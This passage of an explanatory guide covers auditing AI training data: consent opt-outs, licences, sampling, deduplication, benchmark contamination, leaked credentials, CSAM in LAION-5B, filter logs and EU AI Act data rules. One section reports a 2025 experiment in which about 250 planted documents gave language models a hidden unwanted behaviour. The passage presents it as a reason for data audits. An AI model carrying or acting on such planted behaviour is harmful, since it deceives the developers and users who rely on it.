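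Ordinary sites opt out much less often than large ones. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Many owners of the sites that opted out probably never made a decision, since default settings of web platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones.

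Lawenda took his domain lists from Common Crawl, which can't collect pages from sites that block it. To measure the effect, he also drew 10,000 domains at random from the official Slovak register and found that the Common Crawl list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. A team that studies consent using only the pages in its corpus will therefore underestimate how many site owners object.

Respecting opt-outs also changes what a corpus contains. Lawenda cites a 2026 study in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Leaving out the sites that object seems right, but a developer who does so may need to license news from publishers to replace the missing coverage.

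A page that Common Crawl collected in 2019 may belong to a site that began refusing crawlers in 2023. The team should record the crawl date and the robots.txt rules in force then, and check the largest domains' rules again before training. Longpre and colleagues do not claim that a site without restrictions had consented.

The initiative's next audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), traced 3,916 public datasets by hand. YouTube supplied nearly a million hours each of speech and video, while the next most common sources supplied less than 100,000. The table gives shares of tokens for text and of hours for speech and video.

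| | Dataset's own licence is non-commercial | At least one source has a non-commercial restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 21% | 99.8% |
| Speech | 26% | 78% |
| Video | 33% | 99% |

The text figure may overstate the problem because, like the licence audit, it counts the terms of OpenAI and other model developers as restrictions. For speech and video, the restrictions often come from the websites and social media platforms that hosted the recordings, so a permissive licence on the dataset gives little assurance that the recordings are unrestricted.

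### Random samples and the classifiers they test

A random sample works well for measuring anything common. CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion links to images, with captions. Lee and colleagues found watermarks, which usually mean that someone claims ownership, on 106 of the 955 images they checked (11%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 13%). As in the label audit, the size of the collection hardly affects the precision of the estimate.

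To remove the watermarked images, however, the team would need to find them, and only software can check billions of images. Lee and colleagues tested several watermark detectors on a standard benchmark and on images they had checked by hand. These are the results for the detector that did best on the benchmark.

| | Benchmark | Web images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a watermark | 3,299 of 6,588 | 106 of 955 |
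| Detection rate | 96% | 52% |
| Precision | 97% | 43% |

Precision fell partly because fewer of the web images had watermarks. But if the detector had kept its benchmark error rates, its precision on the web images would still have been about 83%, so the detector itself did much worse on them. It tended to mistake other writing in a picture for a watermark. Its overall accuracy was 87%, lower than the 89% that a program would have scored by never reporting a watermark.

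Even a poor classifier can give a usable total if the team knows its error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This detector had a false-alarm rate of 8.7% on the web images. If it flagged 20% of another batch, the estimate would be (0.20 − 0.087) / (0.52 − 0.087), or about 26%. The formula assumes the error rates are the same in the new batch, so the hand-checked sample should come from the collection itself and not from a benchmark.

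*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for spam, pornography and gambling in 11 open Chinese corpora. A program found the character sequences that recurred most often in a small sample of each corpus, and a language model sorted them into categories with the help of web searches. Its labels matched those of experts on 97% of a test set. The polluted share ranged from 0.5% in WuDao to 83% in the Chinese part of OSCAR. In Common Crawl's Chinese pages, it rose from 38% in 2025 to 80% in 2026.

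These percentages cover only sequences of three or more Chinese characters, which excludes many ordinary words, and spam repeats the same long phrases. They therefore don't mean that four in five Chinese pages are spam. Comparing the corpora is more informative, because the five with less than 1% pollution all came from projects that chose their sources or filtered for quality.

### Duplicates and test questions

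Software finds exact duplicates by looking for documents whose texts have the same checksum. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en had at least one identical copy. Deduplication would remove fewer than half, because it keeps one copy of each text. In LAION-2B-en, 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion entries fell into 342 million groups of identical texts, so keeping one from each group would remove 39% of the entries. Removing them would be a mistake for images, though, because the comparison used only the captions. For example, a million entries had the caption "Front Cover", and they may show different books.

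Checksums miss near duplicates, but a chart of document lengths can reveal them. C4's makers had removed exact duplicates, yet certain lengths were still far more common than slightly shorter or longer ones. Some of the documents at these lengths were pages that a phone-lookup site had generated from a template, each with a different phone number.

If a benchmark's questions and answers are in the training data, a model can score well by recalling the answers. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 benchmarks. Fifteen had at least 5% of their test examples in one of the corpora, and RedPajama contained every test example from one of these benchmarks, COPA.

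The effect of overlap between a training collection and a benchmark depends on which parts of the benchmark matched. In one benchmark, a model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 contained 53.6% of the benchmark's sentences but only 1.8% of its questions, because the sentences came from Wikipedia. Training on those sentences would teach a model about the topic but not which sentences answer the questions. Overlap is more damaging in summarisation tests, where C4 contained up to 25% of the reference summaries, which are the expected answers.

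Searches for test questions in training data usually look for a long run of identical words. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a paper on a small language model, used a stricter rule. It rejected a training text if the text shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question and the two were at least 60% alike in order. The last check removed 23 texts. The paper gives the thresholds and counts but says they don't prove the data are free of test questions. The rule would miss a translated or reworded question.

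Another approach is to measure how much the overlap affects a model's score. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) repeated its search under several published rules, then scored its models again without the questions that matched. If the score barely changes, the copies that the search found didn't inflate it much.

### Personal data and working passwords

Searches for personal data rely on patterns, such as the form of an email address. Elazar and colleagues estimated that the English part of the multilingual C4 contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. They checked 100 matches by hand for each corpus and type of data. In C4, 92% of the phone matches were phone numbers, compared with only 7% in LAION-2B-en, where product codes and other long numbers could easily match the pattern. As with flagged labels, checking only the matches can't show what the pattern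 missed.

Passwords and access keys are easier to confirm because they can be tested to see whether they work. Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security, a firm that makes software for finding leaked keys, reported in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (1 June 2026) that it had scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face. Ayrey wrote that the 187 million files contained 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

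The firm has an interest in making the problem look large, and many of the keys were harmless. Half of the exposed databases of the most common type held less than 2.8 megabytes, and names such as "test" suggest that many belonged to tutorials. The more serious finds included 223 keys that could be used to change their owners' code on GitHub, a site where developers share software. Ayrey also describes a credential that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which the firm estimates covers 3.7% of the world's population, but has not yet published the details.

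One key got into the training data because someone had pasted code containing it into a chatbot. A public collection of chatbot conversations included the exchange, which was copied into other datasets about 18 times. Deleting such a key from one file leaves the other copies in place, so a team that finds one should also tell the key's owner or the hosting site, who can have it cancelled. The team shouldn't try the key, because logging in to someone else's account may be illegal.

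### LAION-5B

The non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.85 billion links to images, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* showed that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

Thiel's group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared codes computed from the images with those of known abuse images. It checked only part of the collection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* reports more than 3,000 suspected instances, with a narrower count of 1,008. LAION (2023) says it used its own filters before publication, but they missed these links.

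LAION took the list offline and asked people to delete their copies. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group also called on anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. But LAION couldn't recall copies already downloaded or models already trained on them.

A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) had worked with the Stanford group and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which supplied lists of known links and image codes. LAION compared the dataset with these lists and removed 2,236 of about 5.5 billion links, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

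LAION describes the new version as cleaned of "known links to suspected CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). This wording is suitably cautious, because matching can't find an abuse image that nobody has reported. A team that is offered a dataset derived from LAION-5B should ask which version it came from. It should go to one of the specialist organisations to have the dataset checked for abuse images rather than look for them itself, since viewing or keeping them is generally illegal.

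### Why a list of links is not a fixed dataset

LAION-5B and CommonPool contain the web addresses of images, which each user downloads separately. After the addresses are published, owners take images down, sites close, and a different image can appear at the same address. Lee and colleagues could still download 98.3 million images (77%) from the 128 million links in one release of CommonPool.

Two teams that start from the same list in different years therefore train on different data, and an audit of the first team's images doesn't fully apply to the second's. The missing quarter is unlikely to be random, because some owners delete their pictures when they learn that others are copying them.

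Changed images are more worrying than missing ones because the download appears to succeed. If the list includes checksums, the team can use them to catch these changes. The team should also keep the files it used, where the law allows, and run its checks on those.

### What random samples miss

As in the label audit, if a share p of the records has some fault, a random sample of n records has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of including at least one faulty record, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p records. LAION removed about one in every 2.5 million links, so a random sample would need about 7.5 million links to have a 95% chance of including one of those it removed.

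| What the team is looking for | Frequency | Chance of at least one in 10,000 records | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A watermarked image in CommonPool | 1 in 9 | almost 100% | 26 |
| A link that LAION removed | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.4% | 7.4 million |
| One of 250 documents among 1 billion | 1 in 4 million | 0.25% | 12 million |
| One of 250 documents among 10 billion | 1 in 40 million | 0.025% | 120 million |

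At a minute each, 12 million documents would take one reader about 100 working years.

In an experiment that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025, about 250 deliberately planted documents were enough to give language models an unwanted behaviour. The number hardly changed between small models and ones about 20 times larger, which had trained on far more text. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, so a bigger corpus would offer some protection. If a roughly fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger corpus only makes them harder to find.

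The experiment tested only a simple behaviour (the models produced nonsense), and even the largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. But the result still shows that a clean random sample is no evidence that nobody has tampered with a corpus. Even a reader who drew a planted document might not recognise it.

The Chinese audit shows the same weakness on a more ordinary scale. Sampling measured the amount of pollution well but was worse at listing what it consisted of. A 0.25% sample reproduced each category's share to within about 4% of its value and made the analysis 148 times faster, but it recovered only 77% of the distinct character sequences in the full corpus.

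*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) argues for indexing a whole corpus so that people can search all of it, because small samples can miss rare but serious clusters of problems. Searching works when the team knows what to look for, such as a test question or a leaked key. For faults that nobody has thought of, the team has to rely on knowing who supplied the text and on testing the finished model.

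### A log of what each filter removed

All web corpora go through filters, and a mistake in a filter can affect millions of documents without leaving a trace in the finished corpus. Dodge and colleagues could study C4's filters only because they had rebuilt the corpus at different stages.

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that software identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
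| After all filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist deleted every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, most of them sexual or offensive. It removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the tokens, so the deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones it kept. This is to be expected, because longer texts are more likely to contain at least one word from the list.

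Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law or politics. They also used software to estimate the dialect of each document. The blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

Just 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus were in African American English. The blocklist explains only a small part of this, since the share would have been only about 0.11% without it. Such text may already have been scarce on the web, earlier filters may have removed it, or the software used to identify it may often have missed it. That software was trained on tweets, which differ from most web pages.

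They recommend against using blocklists at all. Zhang and colleagues found so much spam and pornography in lightly filtered corpora that doing without filters isn't realistic. But a blocklist is a poor choice of filter because it can delete a medical article for one word. A fixed list also goes out of date. In the Chinese audit, 96% of the polluted sequences occurred in only one of the 11 corpora, so a list made from one corpus would miss most of the pollution in another.

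For each filter, the log should contain the exact rule, the number of documents and tokens before and after, and the share removed from each language and each large domain. The team should also save a random sample of the deleted documents and have someone read a few hundred of them. That is enough to notice a common mistake, such as a filter that deletes health advice.

### What "representative" can mean for a general-purpose model

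The diabetes file had too few rural patients for a particular region. A general-purpose model's training data has no such region to match, and people give at least four answers about what it should represent.

A corpus could aim to be a representative sample of the web, but nobody has a complete list of what is online. The lists that Lawenda took from Common Crawl covered between 13% of registered domains in Germany and 31% in Poland. A representative sample would also include the web's spam, which no developer wants.

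To represent **the world's people**, a dataset would give each language a share that reflects its number of speakers and each region a share that reflects its population. Longpre and colleagues audited text, speech and video data and measured inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language has the same amount of data and close to 1 if one language has nearly all of it. The coefficient was above 0.7 and had not significantly improved since 2013, even though the number of languages had grown to over 600. Organisations in Africa and South America had produced less than 0.2% of the material. This figure reflects where the dataset makers work rather than whose voices are in the data, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. Proportional shares would be hard to reach because many languages have little written text online, and the alternative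 to finding more is to discard most of the English.

*Consent in Crisis* compared the web sources in training corpora with real chatbot conversations and found that much of the training text had little to do with what people asked. The many small sites in these corpora often belong to shops and organisations. But conversation logs come from people who already use chatbots, so they can't show what a Javanese speaker would ask if the model worked well in Javanese.

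**Coverage.** The corpus should contain enough material for each language, subject and task, whatever share of the corpus that material makes up. This standard fits the earlier evidence on group size best, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. Developers can find that out only by testing the model in each language and on each task.

Coverage seems the most workable aim for training data, while expected use seems a better guide for choosing test questions. Both require the developer to write down which languages and tasks the model is for, and the label "general-purpose" doesn't specify either. A developer who calls a web corpus representative should at least state what it is meant to represent. C4, for example, might be a reasonable sample of the English pages that passed its filters in 2019, but it represents English speakers very poorly.

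## What laws and standards require

In most places, developers may call their training data representative without saying what the data represent. In the European Union, the makers of some AI systems will soon need evidence for that claim. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets data requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, which the Act lists in areas including education, employment and law enforcement. Others are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. If the region in the diabetes example were in the EU, the model would probably be high-risk for the second reason, as medical software.

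### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 sets out the data requirements. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, paragraph 2 covers how the provider (whoever develops the system and puts it on the market) manages its data, and paragraphs 3 and 4 cover the data themselves. These requirements apply to training data, test data and the validation data that developers use to tune a model. For a system that involves no training, such as a set of hand-written rules, only the test data must comply.

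Paragraph 2 starts with the "relevant design choices". The other items match checks that the diabetes team has already made.

| What the provider has to deal with | In the diabetes file |
|---|---|
| The origin of the data and, for personal data, the purpose for which someone first collected them | Two hospital networks, which kept the records to treat patients |
| Preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and merging | The supplier's merge of two extracts |
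| Assumptions about what the data measure | That "no" means no diabetes, rather than no test |
| Whether enough suitable data are available | Only 12 cases among rural women over 75 |
| Likely harmful biases, and measures against them | 11% of rural labels are wrong, compared with 3% of urban ones |
| Gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to fill them | No blood-sugar reading for 42% of rural patients |

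The provider has to look only for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This requirement applies especially when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which could easily happen with the diabetes model. Clinics would test the patients it flags, and the diagnoses would become labels for the next version. Patients it wrongly passed over would stay undiagnosed, so the next version would learn that people like them rarely get diabetes.

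### What the qualifiers allow

Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. These requirements all depend on the system's intended purpose. Summaries often omit the qualifiers. The Commission's own summary, which appears on the same page as the law with a note that it isn't legally binding, gives the rule as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The German engineering association VDE shortens it in a similar way. Someone who read only these summaries might think that a single wrong label breaks the law.

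The Act doesn't list the evidence that would meet each requirement. The table suggests some for the diabetes file.

| Requirement | What the qualifier does | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Ties relevance to the intended purpose | The written intended use, with a reason for each column and for the choice of label |
| Sufficiently representative | Accepts less than a perfect match | A comparison with the region's adults, and test results for each group |
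| Free of errors, to the best extent possible | Accepts errors that the provider could not remove | The audit of 400 charts, the corrections, and the reasons for stopping there |
| Complete, to the best extent possible | Accepts gaps that nobody can fill | Missing values by group, the clinics' explanations, and attempts to recover results |
| Appropriate statistical properties, "where applicable" for groups of people | Limits this to properties and groups that matter for the system | The number of cases in each group, with margins of error |
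| Suited to the place and setting of use, as far as the purpose requires | Excludes local differences that don't affect the task | A comparison of equipment and testing habits at the clinics |

The explanatory text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page applies the same standard to labels, so a provider can't meet it with accurate measurements alone.

"To the best extent possible" is the hardest phrase to apply, because Article 10 doesn't mention cost. On a strict reading, the diabetes team would have to fix every correctable label. At ten minutes a chart, one reviewer would need about two years to check all 20,000. Checking only the 5,000 rural charts would take about five months and would cover an estimated 550 of the 1,000 wrong labels. A team that did this and recorded why it stopped would have a good argument that it had done its best, unlike a team that knew about the rural errors and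 left them alone. Blood-sugar readings that nobody took are different, because no effort can recover them.

The Act doesn't specify whether "sufficiently representative" data should match the population's proportions or include enough of every group. The reference to "appropriate statistical properties" seems to allow either. Paragraph 3 also lets a combination of datasets meet the requirements. If the diabetes team found 5,000 more rural patients elsewhere, the combined 25,000 records would be 40% rural, like the region.

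Providers write the intended purpose, so they have some control over how much the law requires of their data. Once the diabetes team excludes rural women over 75 from the intended use, it no longer needs data that represent them. The exclusion is honest as long as the clinics know about it and follow it, but this means a provider can comply by leaving out the people who are hardest to serve.

No authority has enforced these requirements yet because they are not yet in effect. The interpretations above are therefore based only on the text, and a regulator or court may read it more strictly.

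### The file that a provider has to keep

The provider has to prepare technical documentation that lets authorities and outside assessors check compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents. For data, they include:

- datasheets, where relevant, that describe the training data, their provenance and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained and selected them;
- the labelling procedures and cleaning methods;
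- the main characteristics of the validation and test data;
- test reports, which the people responsible have to date and sign;
- the system's accuracy for the particular groups on which people will use it.

As aai-institute's *Data documentation* points out, the annex names datasheets, so what was a voluntary document becomes part of a legal file. The provider can start from the supplier's datasheet but remains responsible for the system. If the supplier can't explain how it chose the patients, the provider's own documentation will have a gap.

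The Act requires anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, adds fines for breaking this rule. But the rule doesn't mention datasets, so a supplier could argue that it doesn't cover a table of patient records. The diabetes team would do better to include a duty to provide this information in its contract with the supplier.

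The amendments also let smaller companies use a simplified documentation form. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this option now extends to a new category of companies with fewer than 750 employees, subject to financial limits. The form doesn't change the requirements for the data.

### Later deadlines

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted on 8 July, because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later.

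| Kind of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers a whole model line, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Some diagnostic software could therefore stay in use for years without anyone having to show where its training data came from.

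The data rules may also become narrower for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety law already protects people at least as well, so that providers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. If it includes medical devices, parts of Article 10 might not apply to the diabetes model.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A team can't measure how well a model works for an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it, but EU privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. The *Article 4a* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these categories, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation.

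The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The article does not require these newly included organisations to look for bias. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from getting a service. Article 4a took effect with the Omnibus, so teams can use it to prepare for the later deadlines.

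The use must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply.

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures protect the data, including the replacement of names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
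6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would work.

The diabetes team would have a good case for using each patient's ethnicity, because the totals that the hospitals could send instead can't show how well the model works for each group. But on a plain reading, the fourth condition prevents the team from giving the ethnicity column to an outside testing firm. The fifth requires the team to delete the column, after which nobody could repeat the test on the same patients when the model changed.

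Article 4a covers only finding and correcting bias. Health data are also a special category, so the team needs a separate legal ground to train a model on the diabetes file.

The conditions are also hard to turn into a procedure. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025) asked for help and explained why the European working group he leads was not writing a standard for the original version, which had the same six conditions. That version was a permission rather than a requirement, the group had little earlier work to draw on, and nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

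### ISO/IEC 5259-2 and the European draft

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), from ISO/IEC, is already available to buy. Its second part, ISO/IEC 5259-2, covers measures of data quality and how to report them, and groups the measures under 23 characteristics. Fourteen of these, such as accuracy and consistency, would suit almost any database. The standard adds nine more, including four of the five in this table, which gives their ordinary meanings.

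| Characteristic | What it concerns | In the diabetes file |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the values that should be there are present | 82% of patients have a blood-sugar reading, but only 58% of rural ones |
| Auditability | Whether someone can check the records | Possible only through the hospitals' key, and done for 400 records (2%) |
| Balance | How evenly the records fall into categories | 1,600 patients with diabetes and 18,400 without |
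| Diversity | How varied the records are | Patients from only two hospital networks |
| Representativeness | How well the data match the target population | 25% rural, compared with 40% in the region |

A dataset can't always do well on all of these characteristics at once, since improving its balance can make it less representative. A team that reports a score for each one still has to decide which ones matter for its purpose.

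The ISO/IEC standard is voluntary, and following it doesn't by itself establish compliance with Article 10. To establish compliance, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow a listed standard have a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers.

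The standard intended for datasets, prEN 18284, is still a draft. It includes metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In the June 2025 outline Davenport presented, the draft treated raw data and annotations (such as labels) separately. It also covered deliberately planted data, the maintenance and retirement of datasets, and the independence of test data. A companion draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias.

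In February 2026, the drafting group planned to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June. A public enquiry would follow, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development.

A related standard on quality management was out by July 2026, although its enquiry had closed at the end of January with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, as ETUC reported. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) also decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a successful enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. The data standard could therefore be ready before December 2027, but its first edition might contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

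Until the Official Journal lists a standard for datasets, providers have to work out their own methods. Annex IV requires them to describe these methods in detail and list any other standards they used, which could include ISO/IEC 5259-2. Even a finished European standard may not set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", because the right threshold depends on the AI system's purpose.

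### Public summaries of training data

Developers of a high-risk system need only show its documentation to authorities and assessors. Two other laws require developers to publish some information about their training data.

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI systems |
| Timing | The Commission began enforcement in August 2026 | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
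| Level of detail | A "sufficiently detailed summary" | A "high-level summary" |
| Contents | The training content by type of source, including the main datasets and the largest web domains | Twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and any private, copyrighted or synthetic data |

The argument for laws that require companies to disclose their training data is that outsiders can't protect their interests without knowing what data a company used. With that information, copyright holders and privacy groups could check whether a developer had respected their rights, researchers could look for likely sources of bias, and customers could compare products. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) sets out this case before criticising it.

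So far, developers have disclosed little. OpenAI's summary under the Californian law lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Authors cannot tell from it whether the company used their books. xAI challenged that law in court, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and forces the company to speak. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. According to Orr, copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason to stay vague, since a detailed list could become evidence against them.

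He also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found in December 2025 that training data was among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. AB 2013 took effect a month later, so the finding supports the case for a law but isn't evidence of how well this one works.

Orr's main criticism would apply even to a detailed summary, because a list of contents doesn't explain why a developer chose them or how anyone could object. For example, companies don't disclose how their crawlers select pages, though research on crawlers suggests that the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. He also argues that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into a tidy story, which hides the points where someone could have decided differently.

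The blocklist used on C4 supports his view, because it removed 42% of the documents in African American English, and a list of the finished corpus's contents would not have revealed that. But researchers found that patents.google.com was the largest source in C4, and that LAION-5B contained links to abuse images, by examining the datasets' contents. Knowing the contents often leads people to ask about the reasons for them, so it makes sense to require both.

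For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers design choices and assumptions, and Annex IV requires documentation of the rationale for the main design choices. Developers of general-purpose models could publish a similar account of their data filters without revealing the data, although some would probably call the account a trade secret, as well as the data.

### China's inspections

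Chinese police inspected registered AI models and services across the country during 2026 and found that more than 60% of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published the results on its WeChat account on 6 December, according to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026).

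The bureau didn't give the number of companies inspected or name any of them. Without knowing how the police chose the companies and what counted as a problem, nobody can tell whether 60% is typical of the industry. The figure could include problems as different as stolen personal data and a missing log entry. A separate finding, that more than 200 services had failed to implement a national cybersecurity scheme, concerns security rather than the quality of training data.

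The bureau reported that a leading developer, which it didn't name, had left the vetting and training of its outsourced labelling workers entirely to its suppliers and did not oversee the work. Such a company can't explain how its labels were produced. The diabetes team has the same problem when its supplier doesn't know what "no" means.

The bureau urged companies to keep records throughout the life of their data so they can trace where the data came from and explain each use. It announced no penalties but warned that being unable to show evidence of their controls could count against companies in future inspections.
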